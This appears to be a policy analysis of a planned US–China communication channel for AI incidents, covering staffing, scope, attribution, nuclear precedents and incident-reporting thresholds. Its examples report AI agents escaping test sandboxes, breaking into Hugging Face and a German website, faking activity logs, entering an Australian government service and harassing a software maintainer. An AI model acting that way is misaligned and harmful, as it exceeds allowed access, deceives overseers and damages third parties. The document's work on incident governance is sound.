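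When the sender is supplying information, the other government only has to confirm that it received the message. At hour 14 in the Shanghai case, Washington could send a list of the rented servers, and the bank's engineers could block them before anyone in Beijing had drafted a reply. Confirmation is not enough when the sender needs help. In 2016 the Chinese ship acknowledged the American radio messages but kept the drone, and a National Security Archive account says the standoff that followed lasted a week. If only a Chinese company could shut down the agents in New York, American officials would need somebody in China to act. Chinese leaders would have to authorise a few steps in advance, such as letting the duty officer pass a warning straight to the company.

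Karson and Koh want the two sides to exchange messages regularly, so that staff know the procedure and each other. Regular messages helped the Moscow line, but the Defense Telephone Link shows that regular contact alone does not get the other side to answer. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff picked up test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and nothing happened. When Chinese vessels were harassing an American surveillance ship in March 2009, the telephone "just rang", a US Navy adviser recalled. It took about 24 hours for officials from the two militaries to speak.

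Routine traffic on an AI line should therefore include some mildly awkward messages. A company might report that one of its agents had probed a foreign server and that engineers had stopped it within minutes. Handling such cases would show, while little was at stake, whether staff had permission to deal with bad news. The yearly meeting in the Defense Telephone Link's rules, at which both sides discuss every call that either proposed, is also worth copying. A government that left a message unanswered would then at least have to explain why.

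Karson and Koh would also have civilians run the line, for instance diplomats and government AI specialists on each side. Military contacts are usually among the first things Beijing cuts when it is angry, and it cancelled several military dialogues after Pelosi's visit. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has technical staff and is close to the leadership, so it might get a message to the right engineers without passing it through many layers of hierarchy. But the ministry that failed to answer in 2001 was also civilian, and its promises did not bind the armed forces. American diplomats arrived in Hainan expecting to see the crew, but the officers there made them wait until late the next day. A civilian regulator might have similar trouble if the agents were inside a military network.

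Unofficial channels have a better record than their status suggests. The 2020 call succeeded partly because of Track 2 talks, unofficial meetings between scholars, retired officers and former officials. Participants told the Pentagon about China's fears, so Milley knew what he had to reassure his counterpart about. Before the 2001 collision, Prueher had made a point of having tea with two men close to Jiang, one of them a banker. He later sent messages through them when he thought the foreign ministry was not passing on his views accurately.

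Such contacts are less exposed to official displeasure, and nobody has to treat what is said in them as a government's position, but they take years to build. Freeman and McFarland, who both worked at the U.S. Institute of Peace before its closure, warn that the United States has been losing the institutions that kept these talks going. They suggest a non-political coordinator attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on when the president changed and whom Chinese officials could get to know.

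In an AI emergency, the most useful unofficial contacts would probably be engineers. A security specialist at an American AI company who already knew a counterpart at a Chinese bank could send a list of server addresses within minutes of discovering that an AI had escaped. The bank's engineers could check the addresses against their own logs and would have evidence to show their government before it decided what to believe.

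## Designing the US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an official channel for AI incidents, which each government described in a single sentence. Most of the design work remained, though researchers had already started on it. One question was who should staff the channel, since an engineer can send a list of server addresses but cannot speak for a government.

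### From Woodside to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Delegations held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* likens that round to "setting up the table" and finds no concrete result in the public accounts. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle was useful, but it did not set out what either side should do if an AI system malfunctioned.

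Official talks then lapsed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls the gap of more than two years remarkable, given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition.

In May 2026 President Trump visited Beijing, and the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American officials described the purpose of the talks differently. Karson and Koh report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to begin work within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while Trump spoke of "guardrails".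 In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first talks would not take place until September.

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to be national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. Greer said export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded, although Beijing has long wanted to reopen them. Chinese officials would not say publicly whether they accepted the proposal, but by Friday the White House was announcing the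 channel.

Karson and Koh had worried that Beijing might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it had with earlier arrangements. They thought the best protection was for both governments to feel about equally at risk, so that neither could treat the channel as a favour to the other. Beijing agreed quickly even though chips were not up for negotiation, which is some evidence that it wanted the channel for its own sake. But the two governments also agreed that week to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and extended a trade truce, so outsiders cannot tell whether the channel was part of a larger bargain.

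Bessent discussed the dialogue again in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. According to a Xinhua report on the same event, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), he described the dialogue as something the two countries were still establishing.

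Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen later that month. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Like the Lima agreement, these are principles, and they don't specify whom a Chinese duty officer should call in Washington about a damaged bank.

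### One agreement, two texts

The two governments published separate summaries of the September agreement. The American summary is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces its passage on AI in full. The Chinese summary is item 7 of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

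| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

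The most visible difference is the name. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry used only "AI". Trump uses his term for AI in general, so the two sides probably mean the same thing, but the difference could still cause trouble in an emergency. The agents in the Shanghai case are capable, but few people would call them superintelligent, and an official who wanted to avoid an awkward conversation could argue that theirs was not a super intelligence incident. Agreeing on a short definition would prevent this.

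In these texts, the two governments agreed to set up a channel but did not promise to use it. The texts do not define an incident, set a deadline for replies or name an office at either end. On 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit opened in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack unless the two share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

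EconoTimes also reports that Bessent said either government would be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving "its" SI models. If that means the sender's own models, Washington could use the channel at hour 14 of the Shanghai case to warn Beijing about the escaped agents. But Beijing would have no obvious way to use it at hour 6, because the agents are not Chinese and it would only have a question to ask. One word in a report of a speech is weak evidence of what the negotiators intend. Still, the rules should state that a victim can open a case, because the victim will often know about the incident first.

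The Chinese text also says the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that such steps suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If the memorandum and the AI channel both go ahead, the governments will have a new line for AI incidents and separate rules for military crises, and an accident could easily fall under both.

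### Three designs

Christian Ruhl's 2024 proposal for a text-only line with automatic receipts deals mainly with how messages are sent. Ruhl also suggests notices about new military systems, which would extend the proposal to military affairs.

Karson and Koh begin with the people who staff each end of the channel. They find that existing lines fall short on speed, expertise, agreed procedures and resilience to political quarrels. Because of the gap in expertise, an officer on the Defense Telephone Link could report that a group of AI agents had left their test environment, but probably could not judge whether that was a nuisance or an emergency, or ask a sensible follow-up question.

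Their channel would be voluntary and would carry only information. They call its messages "notifications" because "reporting" suggests a duty to a regulator. These limits make the channel easy to accept, particularly for an American administration suspicious of international rules, and neither side gains an advantage by signing first. Because the channel is voluntary, a government that keeps quiet about an accident has broken no promise, so after the Shanghai accident Beijing could complain only that Washington had been unfriendly.

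The channel would have three tiers, each with its own rules for when the two sides use it and how it operates. Karson and Koh draw here on a distinction made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The Shanghai case shows why these activities need different rules. Months before the accident, specialists might use the channel to compare ways of blocking runaway agents, and they could wait a week for an answer. At hour 14, Washington would send the list of rented servers, which Beijing would need within minutes. The two sides' engineers might then have to work together for a day or more to cut the agents off, which would require a conference line and permission to share logs.

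They also suggest building a standard notification form from existing work, such as the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents. A form saves time in the same way as the six code words of 1977. It also helps a tired official remember to include the facts the other side needs, such as which accounts the agents are using and whether they are still running.

Godek and Elmgren, from the same institute, propose a standing dialogue around the channel. The two governments would use it to agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists. The governments would introduce this structure in phases.

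Unofficial work on definitions has already begun. American and Chinese experts have compared their understanding of "loss of control" in a long-running series of meetings, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*. They also worked through scenarios involving non-state actors and AI systems that behave inconsistently. Officials could start with the vocabulary from these talks.

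Seats for industry make sense because a company will usually know about an escape before its government does. The Shanghai agents' developer knew four hours before Washington did. American negotiators seem to have had a similar idea in September. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that they planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. But companies may hesitate to describe a failure in front of their main foreign competitors. It would be easier to have them discuss procedures in the subgroup and send the details of a live incident only to the officials who run the channel.

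The September agreement has the same two parts, a dialogue and a channel, and Karson and Koh think the channel may fit best within or alongside the dialogue. The same people would then write the procedures and use them. But if Beijing suspended the dialogue to protest, for example, arms sales to Taiwan, the channel could stop too. A short separate agreement could keep the channel open when other talks stop, just as a separate agreement kept Russia's missile notices going after the suspension of New START.

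### A civilian or a military host

Karson and Koh propose that the State Department run the American end, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers. The State Department already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, so it has the necessary duty officers and equipment. CAISI has agreements with the major American laboratories to evaluate models before release. In the Shanghai case, a State Department officer would receive the account details from Beijing at hour 6, and someone at CAISI would know whom to call at the company.

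Karson and Koh suggest that the foreign ministry lead on the Chinese side, working with the Cyberspace Administration, or possibly that the Cyberspace Administration lead instead. The ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart and handles most of China's AI diplomacy, including a dialogue with Britain, but it lacks technical staff. The Cyberspace Administration assesses the security of AI models before release and could reach engineers faster. It is both a Party organ and a state body, and Karson and Koh advise that it take part as a state body.

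Each choice of agency has a drawback that the other side will notice. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip export controls, and Chinese officials may suspect that details of an accident in a Chinese laboratory will reach the people who write those controls. Americans might likewise worry about describing a weakness in an American model to the regulator of its Chinese rivals. A rule limiting use of the information to dealing with the incident would help a little, but neither side could check that the other was obeying it. The sender's best protection is to leave out details the recipient does not need, such as how a model was trained when engineers only have to block the server running it.

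So far the Treasury has done most of the talking for the United States. Bessent made the proposal and has since explained it in public, and his counterpart, He Lifeng, is a vice premier. Ministers of their rank can get decisions quickly, which matters especially in Beijing. An attack on a bank would also fall within the Treasury's normal business. But Bessent and He also negotiate about tariffs, so hosting the channel at the Treasury would tie it to the most contentious part of the relationship. It seems better for the Treasury to finish the negotiations and then hand the channel to an agency with less to bargain over.

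The main argument for a civilian host, and a good one, is that Beijing tends to cut military contacts during disputes. Most of the likely accidents also involve private companies. But military command centres are staffed around the clock, and some accidents will reach them first. The agents could, for example, spread from the Shanghai bank to a Chinese air force logistics network. Chinese commanders would see this as an American intrusion into a military system and would probably use the military channel, while the Cyberspace Administration was still exchanging server addresses with CAISI. Washington might then send two accounts of the same event, written by different people an hour apart, and Beijing would have reason to ask which was true.

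Godek and Elmgren deal with this partly by including cybersecurity representatives from both military and civilian bodies. They would also adapt existing defence channels, such as the MMCA talks and the Defense Telephone Link, for incidents involving physical military AI, such as a stray drone. That division is sensible for drones and ships, but when software crosses between civilian and military networks, one office should draft every message and send the same numbered text over both lines. A State Department official directs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with a senior military officer as deputy. Karson and Koh cite that arrangement as a model but would give the deputy's post to CAISI. Adding a military liaison as well would cost one salary and make it harder for the Pentagon to give a different account.

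### Narrow or broad scope

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends starting with a short list of narrowly defined risks that the two sides can treat as technical problems, with each sharing its methods for handling them. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides have rebuilt some trust, and any talks on export controls should proceed separately. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even that.

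Some Chinese writers would also accept limits on cooperation. Teng, an expert quoted in China Daily, would confine it to areas of shared risk, such as AI-enabled cybercrime, attacks by non-state actors, crisis communication and the protection of critical infrastructure. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary published a week after the Washington summit, is more ambitious. It expresses hope that the dialogue will reduce misjudgement through agreement on the limits of AI's use, joint risk assessment and ways to handle sudden dangers.

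A narrow channel is easier to agree on and gives each side fewer reasons to walk out, but it does nothing to make accidents rarer. A Chinese official could fairly object that Beijing would be told promptly about each American accident but have no say in the tests that caused it. An incident agreement with rules on testing would address this objection, but in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. His remark in Shenzhen about "joint guardrails" may mean that he has changed his position. Washington and Moscow took nine years to get from the hotline to the Incidents at Sea Agreement. AI developers will replace their models many times in nine years, so Washington and Beijing should begin discussing rules for tests while they are still setting up the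 line.

Scope also depends on what caused the incident. Karson and Koh would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft of models by third parties, misuse by non-state actors and unintended effects across borders, and would send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" elsewhere. This correctly describes what the two governments have in common, but it is flawed as a rule for deciding who may use the line, because a victim rarely knows the cause at the start. At hour 6, Chinese officials have not yet ruled out an American attack. If they must first decide that they are dealing with an accident, they cannot use the channel during the hours when they most need it.

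Defining the scope by what a victim can observe would be better. Either side could open a case when automated activity from the other's companies, servers or models was doing serious damage, whatever the reason. The 1977 emergency codes worked this way. A paper on the website of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua warns that governments could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. Requiring the victim to distinguish accidents from attacks before calling would not reduce that risk.

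The same paper lists AI-assisted biological attacks by small groups as another shared danger. Karson and Koh's definition of an incident would probably cover such an attack, since it would endanger many lives and call for an urgent response. The staff they have in mind are software specialists, but a duty officer with a list of health ministry contacts could pass on a warning about a pathogen well enough. A separate procedure for biology would take longer to write, but the line could open before it is finished.

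### Two countries or more

A line between two governments is quicker to set up and easier to keep private than a multilateral one. Karson and Koh prefer it because the United States and China lead in frontier AI, and because each additional country brings its own agenda. Both governments have so far preferred it too, but for different reasons. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue in September but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

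China's usual position is closer to the opposite. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter told Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, that the new channel looked more like the American approach. The reporter said China had supported cooperation among many countries and a wide agenda that included ethical guidelines, while Washington wanted warnings between particular parties. Guo did not accept or deny this. Beijing evidently sees no contradiction between working through the United Nations and having a channel with Washington. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep in touch with the Americans through the dialogue.

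AI accidents will not always involve both the United States and China. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident itself and said it had found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. Australia is an American ally and was unlikely to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a similar service in India or Brazil, officials there would have had no special line to Washington.

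The Shanghai case also requires cooperation from Singapore, where the rented servers are. If the company has lost control of its account, only the hosting firm or the Singaporean authorities can switch them off directly. If the American duty officer has to explain everything again to a Singaporean official who has never seen the form, the agents will have more time to act.

Separate lines between every pair of countries would soon become unwieldy, since ten countries would need 45. A common hub would need only ten connections, but officials would write more guardedly if they thought nine other governments might read the message. Washington and Beijing could put off the choice by keeping their line to themselves and using a notification format that other governments had also adopted. An officer could then remove a few sensitive details and forward the rest to Singapore at once. Karson and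 Koh leave room for other countries to join later, and a common format would make joining much easier.

### The case for keeping attribution out

Karson and Koh would keep attribution off the channel, along with intelligence exchange and wider arguments about AI governance.

Speed is a large part of the case for this rule. A duty officer can send a server address as soon as an engineer has confirmed it, but a government has to consult its intelligence agencies, its lawyers and probably its leaders before saying who was responsible. In Beijing that could take days. Facts are also easier to take back. If Chinese responders send a wrong address at hour 6, they can correct it at hour 7. An accusation that the United States has attacked a Chinese bank would be much harder to retract, and American officials would spend the next hour drafting a rebuttal instead of calling the company.

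Accusations achieved little on the older hotlines, whether about the 1973 ceasefire or the 2016 election. To support an accusation, a government might also have to reveal how it monitors its own networks or someone else's. Sharing the address of a hostile server would reveal much less.

The objection is that the receiving government most wants to know whether the other government ordered the attack. If Washington followed the rule strictly and sent a list of servers at hour 14 without mentioning its own role, Chinese officials could reasonably wonder why. A guilty government might also welcome the rule, since it could keep supplying minor technical details while the victim could not voice its suspicions on the line.

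Separating technical, legal and political attribution removes much of this difficulty. Technical attribution cannot be kept out of the channel, because identifying the account behind an attack also identifies a company, and the duty officers need that information to stop the agents. Legal and political attribution can wait, and they belong in letters between foreign ministries or in a conversation between the presidents.

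The denial could be a standard line on the form, in which the sender states whether any of its government's agencies directed the activity or knew of it, as far as officials have established by a given time. Stating the time would protect a sender whose first account turned out to be wrong, as Johnson's message about the Liberty did. At hour 14, an American official might have heard from the company and the NSA but not yet from the Pentagon, and should say so.

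The agreement should also provide that a notification is not an admission of legal responsibility. Otherwise American lawyers will want to review every message before it is sent, in case someone later cites it as an admission.

Karson and Koh's rule also creates a problem if the victim blames a state partway through the incident. Chinese leaders might decide at hour 20 that the agents were an American weapon. Since state-attributed incidents belong elsewhere, the case would leave the channel, and the engineers would lose contact while the agents were still inside the bank. The two governments should agree beforehand to continue the technical exchange until someone has stopped the agents, whatever their leaders are saying about each other in public.

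## Deciding when to warn, and being believed

The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 will help in the Shanghai case only if an American official decides that the escaped agents warrant a message. At hour 14 that official has a company's account of what happened, but no rule on how serious an incident must be before the United States tells Beijing. Governments have written such rules for nuclear accidents, where a warning delayed until there was proof might arrive after the fallout.

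### What the nuclear agreements require

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement on 30 September 1971. It grew out of their talks on limiting strategic weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), both delegations were worried about accidental war, so they set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and one on improving the hotline.

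Each side must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. It must do the same if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, and this could create such a risk. It must also give advance notice of any missile launch that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side may send information or ask for it.

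This wording lets officials warn early, because a detonation only has to be possible and the sender does not have to know the cause or own the weapon. A government that does own the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. But the agreement lets each government judge whether an incident could lead to war, and it does not list what a notification should contain. The launch rule also required no notice for a missile fired in another direction. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) describes how earlier agreements had covered only some launches, a gap the two governments closed that year.

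The other nuclear model followed the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radioactivity. Five months later, governments meeting in Vienna adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The government responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must promptly send whatever it knows about the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility, the "assumed or established cause", the release and the weather affecting its spread. It adds further details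 as the emergency develops. Every member keeps a contact point open at all hours and, as far as practicable, answers follow-up questions promptly.

Several of these provisions would suit AI accidents. The convention covers accidents at private facilities, so a government cannot stay silent on the grounds that a company was to blame. A first report may contain an assumed cause, so an American official could write "escaped from a test, according to the developer" at hour 14 without waiting for an inquiry. Reports also include a weather forecast, which neighbours need to predict where the radioactivity will go next. The equivalent for Chinese engineers would be a list of the accounts, passwords and networks that the agents could use.

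The comparison with nuclear accidents is weaker on governments' incentives to warn. Any country with a detector can measure fallout, so a government that hides a reactor accident will probably be found out, as the Soviet government was after Chernobyl. AI agents may leave no trace outside the networks they enter, so a government could reasonably hope that nobody would connect the agents to its companies.

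In 2024 Ruhl proposed an AI Incidents Measures Agreement modelled on the 1971 agreement, and described two situations where it might help. In the first, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States tells the Chinese military that the drone's actions are unintended. In the second, China learns that an AI system from a laboratory in a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Neither China nor the United States owns that system, so an AI agreement would need the 1971 rule that a government can report an incident it has only observed.

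When Ruhl suggested notices of major training runs, a 2023 executive order required American companies to report such runs to the US government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the government may no longer have the information it would promise to share. Ruhl also does not say how serious an AI incident must be to require a warning.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a way to decide whether an AI incident needs an international response. They drew on rules from public health, finance, nuclear safety and AI law, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria. Officials would apply these in order and classify the incident as "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if governments should share information or offer help, or "discard" if it needs no international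 response.

Officials first ask whether AI helped to cause the incident, and then whether existing law excludes it, as the law often does with military systems. Under the third criterion, a few kinds of incident go straight to escalation, even if no one has yet been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control over a model. The idea for this criterion comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

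For anything else, officials check whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones and, if it does, assess them together. They then ask what kind of harm occurred, whether it is severe, whether containing it takes more than one country, and whether permanent damage in one country affects others. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems.

Gomez and colleagues worked through ten incidents in this way.

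| Incident | Relevant facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked espionage using Claude | Met the criterion for immediate escalation | Escalate |
| Sexualised fake images made with Grok | About 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Little harm so far, but much possible | Alert |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Many small harms with no single event | Escalate |
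| AI agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its code | Operator and model unidentified | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | AI involvement unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Military exclusion | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a future school shooter's chats | AI did not cause the attack | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence's influence campaigns | Linked incidents across borders | Escalate |
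| Pro-Russian websites seeding AI training data | Linked incidents across borders | Escalate |

Five incidents escalated, two produced alerts and three dropped out. The software maintainer's case was surprising because it was the only one chosen to represent loss of control, yet it produced only an alert. One likely reason is that nobody knew who was running the agent, so an assessor could not tell whether a developer had lost control of it or somebody had told it to behave that way.

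The test shows how the criteria sort incidents, but there were no agreed right answers to check the results against. Gomez and colleagues chose and assessed the ten incidents themselves, and they accept that other assessors might have judged differently. Two of the escalations also look fragile, because neither the fake images nor the psychological harm reached the "severe" level in any single category on the quantified scale. Both escalations depended on a judgement about the total.

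The second criterion, which excludes military systems, would need to change for a hotline between Washington and Beijing. A civilian regulator has good reason to leave those systems to others, but on a hotline the exclusion would rule out a warning about Ruhl's stray drone, one of the accidents most likely to alarm a rival.

In the Shanghai bank case, the criteria lead to different decisions depending on who applies them. At hour 6, Chinese responders can see failing payments and an American company's account. Even if they suspect AI agents, they cannot know that the developer has lost control of them. A few hours of failed payments would probably fall short of "severe", so the criteria would justify an alert at most. At hour 10, the company knows that its agents are outside their test environment, and under the third criterion it should escalate at once, however small the damage.

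### Why confirmed harm is a late trigger

Many reporting rules apply only once somebody has suffered harm. This works for car crashes, where the harm and its cause are in the same place, but after an AI escape they may be on different continents. The developer can see that its agents have escaped but can't see into the networks they have entered, while the victim sees the damage but not the test that led to it. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm occurs when no single party can see both the cause and the harm, there is little time to act, and severe, irreversible harm is likely.

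If American law required confirmed harm before a warning, the company in the Shanghai case would have to find out at hour 10 whether the agents had damaged anything, perhaps by phoning a Chinese bank. Meanwhile, Chinese officials would be forming their own view of the attack, which they had traced to the United States four hours earlier. A warning could still help stop the agents, but each hour of delay would make it less likely to change the officials' view.

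An earlier trigger would produce more false alarms. California's government has counted dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If Washington messaged Beijing about every escape, Chinese duty officers would soon stop reading the messages carefully. One solution is two thresholds. Companies would tell their own government about every loss of control, and that government would warn another country only when the agents had reached, or might reach, the other country's networks. The nuclear convention similarly requires no notification of an accident that threatens nobody abroad.

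Officials will still disagree about borderline cases. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether an event has crossed it, can block coordinated action. A duty officer should therefore be free to send a message about an incident that may not meet the threshold. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow already work this way, sometimes carrying messages unconnected to any treaty as well as treaty notifications (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*).

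### What companies must tell their governments

A government can warn only of what it knows, and it will probably depend on the developer to tell it about an AI accident. California's SB 53, the first American law of its kind, took effect in January 2026. Its text (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. The third kind is harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

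Lawmakers set these limits deliberately. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, one amendment to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

The law was tested within months, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, an official in the governor's emergency office, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which might have put the hack in the fourth category. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because the exclusion is for tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. Even if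 the exclusion didn't apply, the state would also have had to show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

The hack also shows that a victim may wait days for an explanation. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing. A reporting deadline that runs from the developer's discovery would have started only after the attack had been stopped. Hugging Face faced an unexplained attack even though both companies had strong American ties. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same, Americans would probably call it cyber-espionage and eventually respond with an indictment or sanctions.

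Another incident did cross a border. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, but the public did not hear about it until Reuters reported it in September. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover it either.

The Shanghai case would probably fall outside SB 53 as well, because nobody has died or been injured and the damage may be well under $1 billion. If it did qualify, the company would have 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. The 15-day report would go to California's emergency office, which "may" pass it to the federal government but does not have to. Washington might learn of the incident two weeks after Beijing had reached a conclusion. In practice, a company might call federal officials sooner. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face hack.

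The European Union's AI Act is broader but has a similar weakness. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues find that all four require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. The Shanghai bank might be critical infrastructure, but a payment outage that engineers fix the next day is not irreversible. The company might still have to report financial losses as harm to property if they were serious enough.

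New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes requiring reports within 24 hours, whether or not harm has occurred. Before releasing a model, its developer would write down why it posed no threat to national security. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened one of those claims, including a near miss. For example, a developer that had claimed its agents could not leave a closed network would have to report even one escape. But the proposal applies to models after public release, so it would not have covered the Shanghai agents, which were still in a test. Extending it to internal use, which Ortega thinks is possible in principle, would close that gap.

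California is reconsidering its own rules. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November to widen incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, likewise says California must make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

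Drafting a wider definition may take years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still had no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. A narrow rule would be quicker to write. For example, it could require companies to tell the federal government within an hour of discovering that their agents have entered a system without permission. Under that rule, the government would have known about the Shanghai case by hour 11.

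### When a warning should change minds

Suppose that Washington does send a warning. Beijing must still decide whether to believe that the attack was an accident. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate in the light of new evidence, helps to show what the warning is worth:

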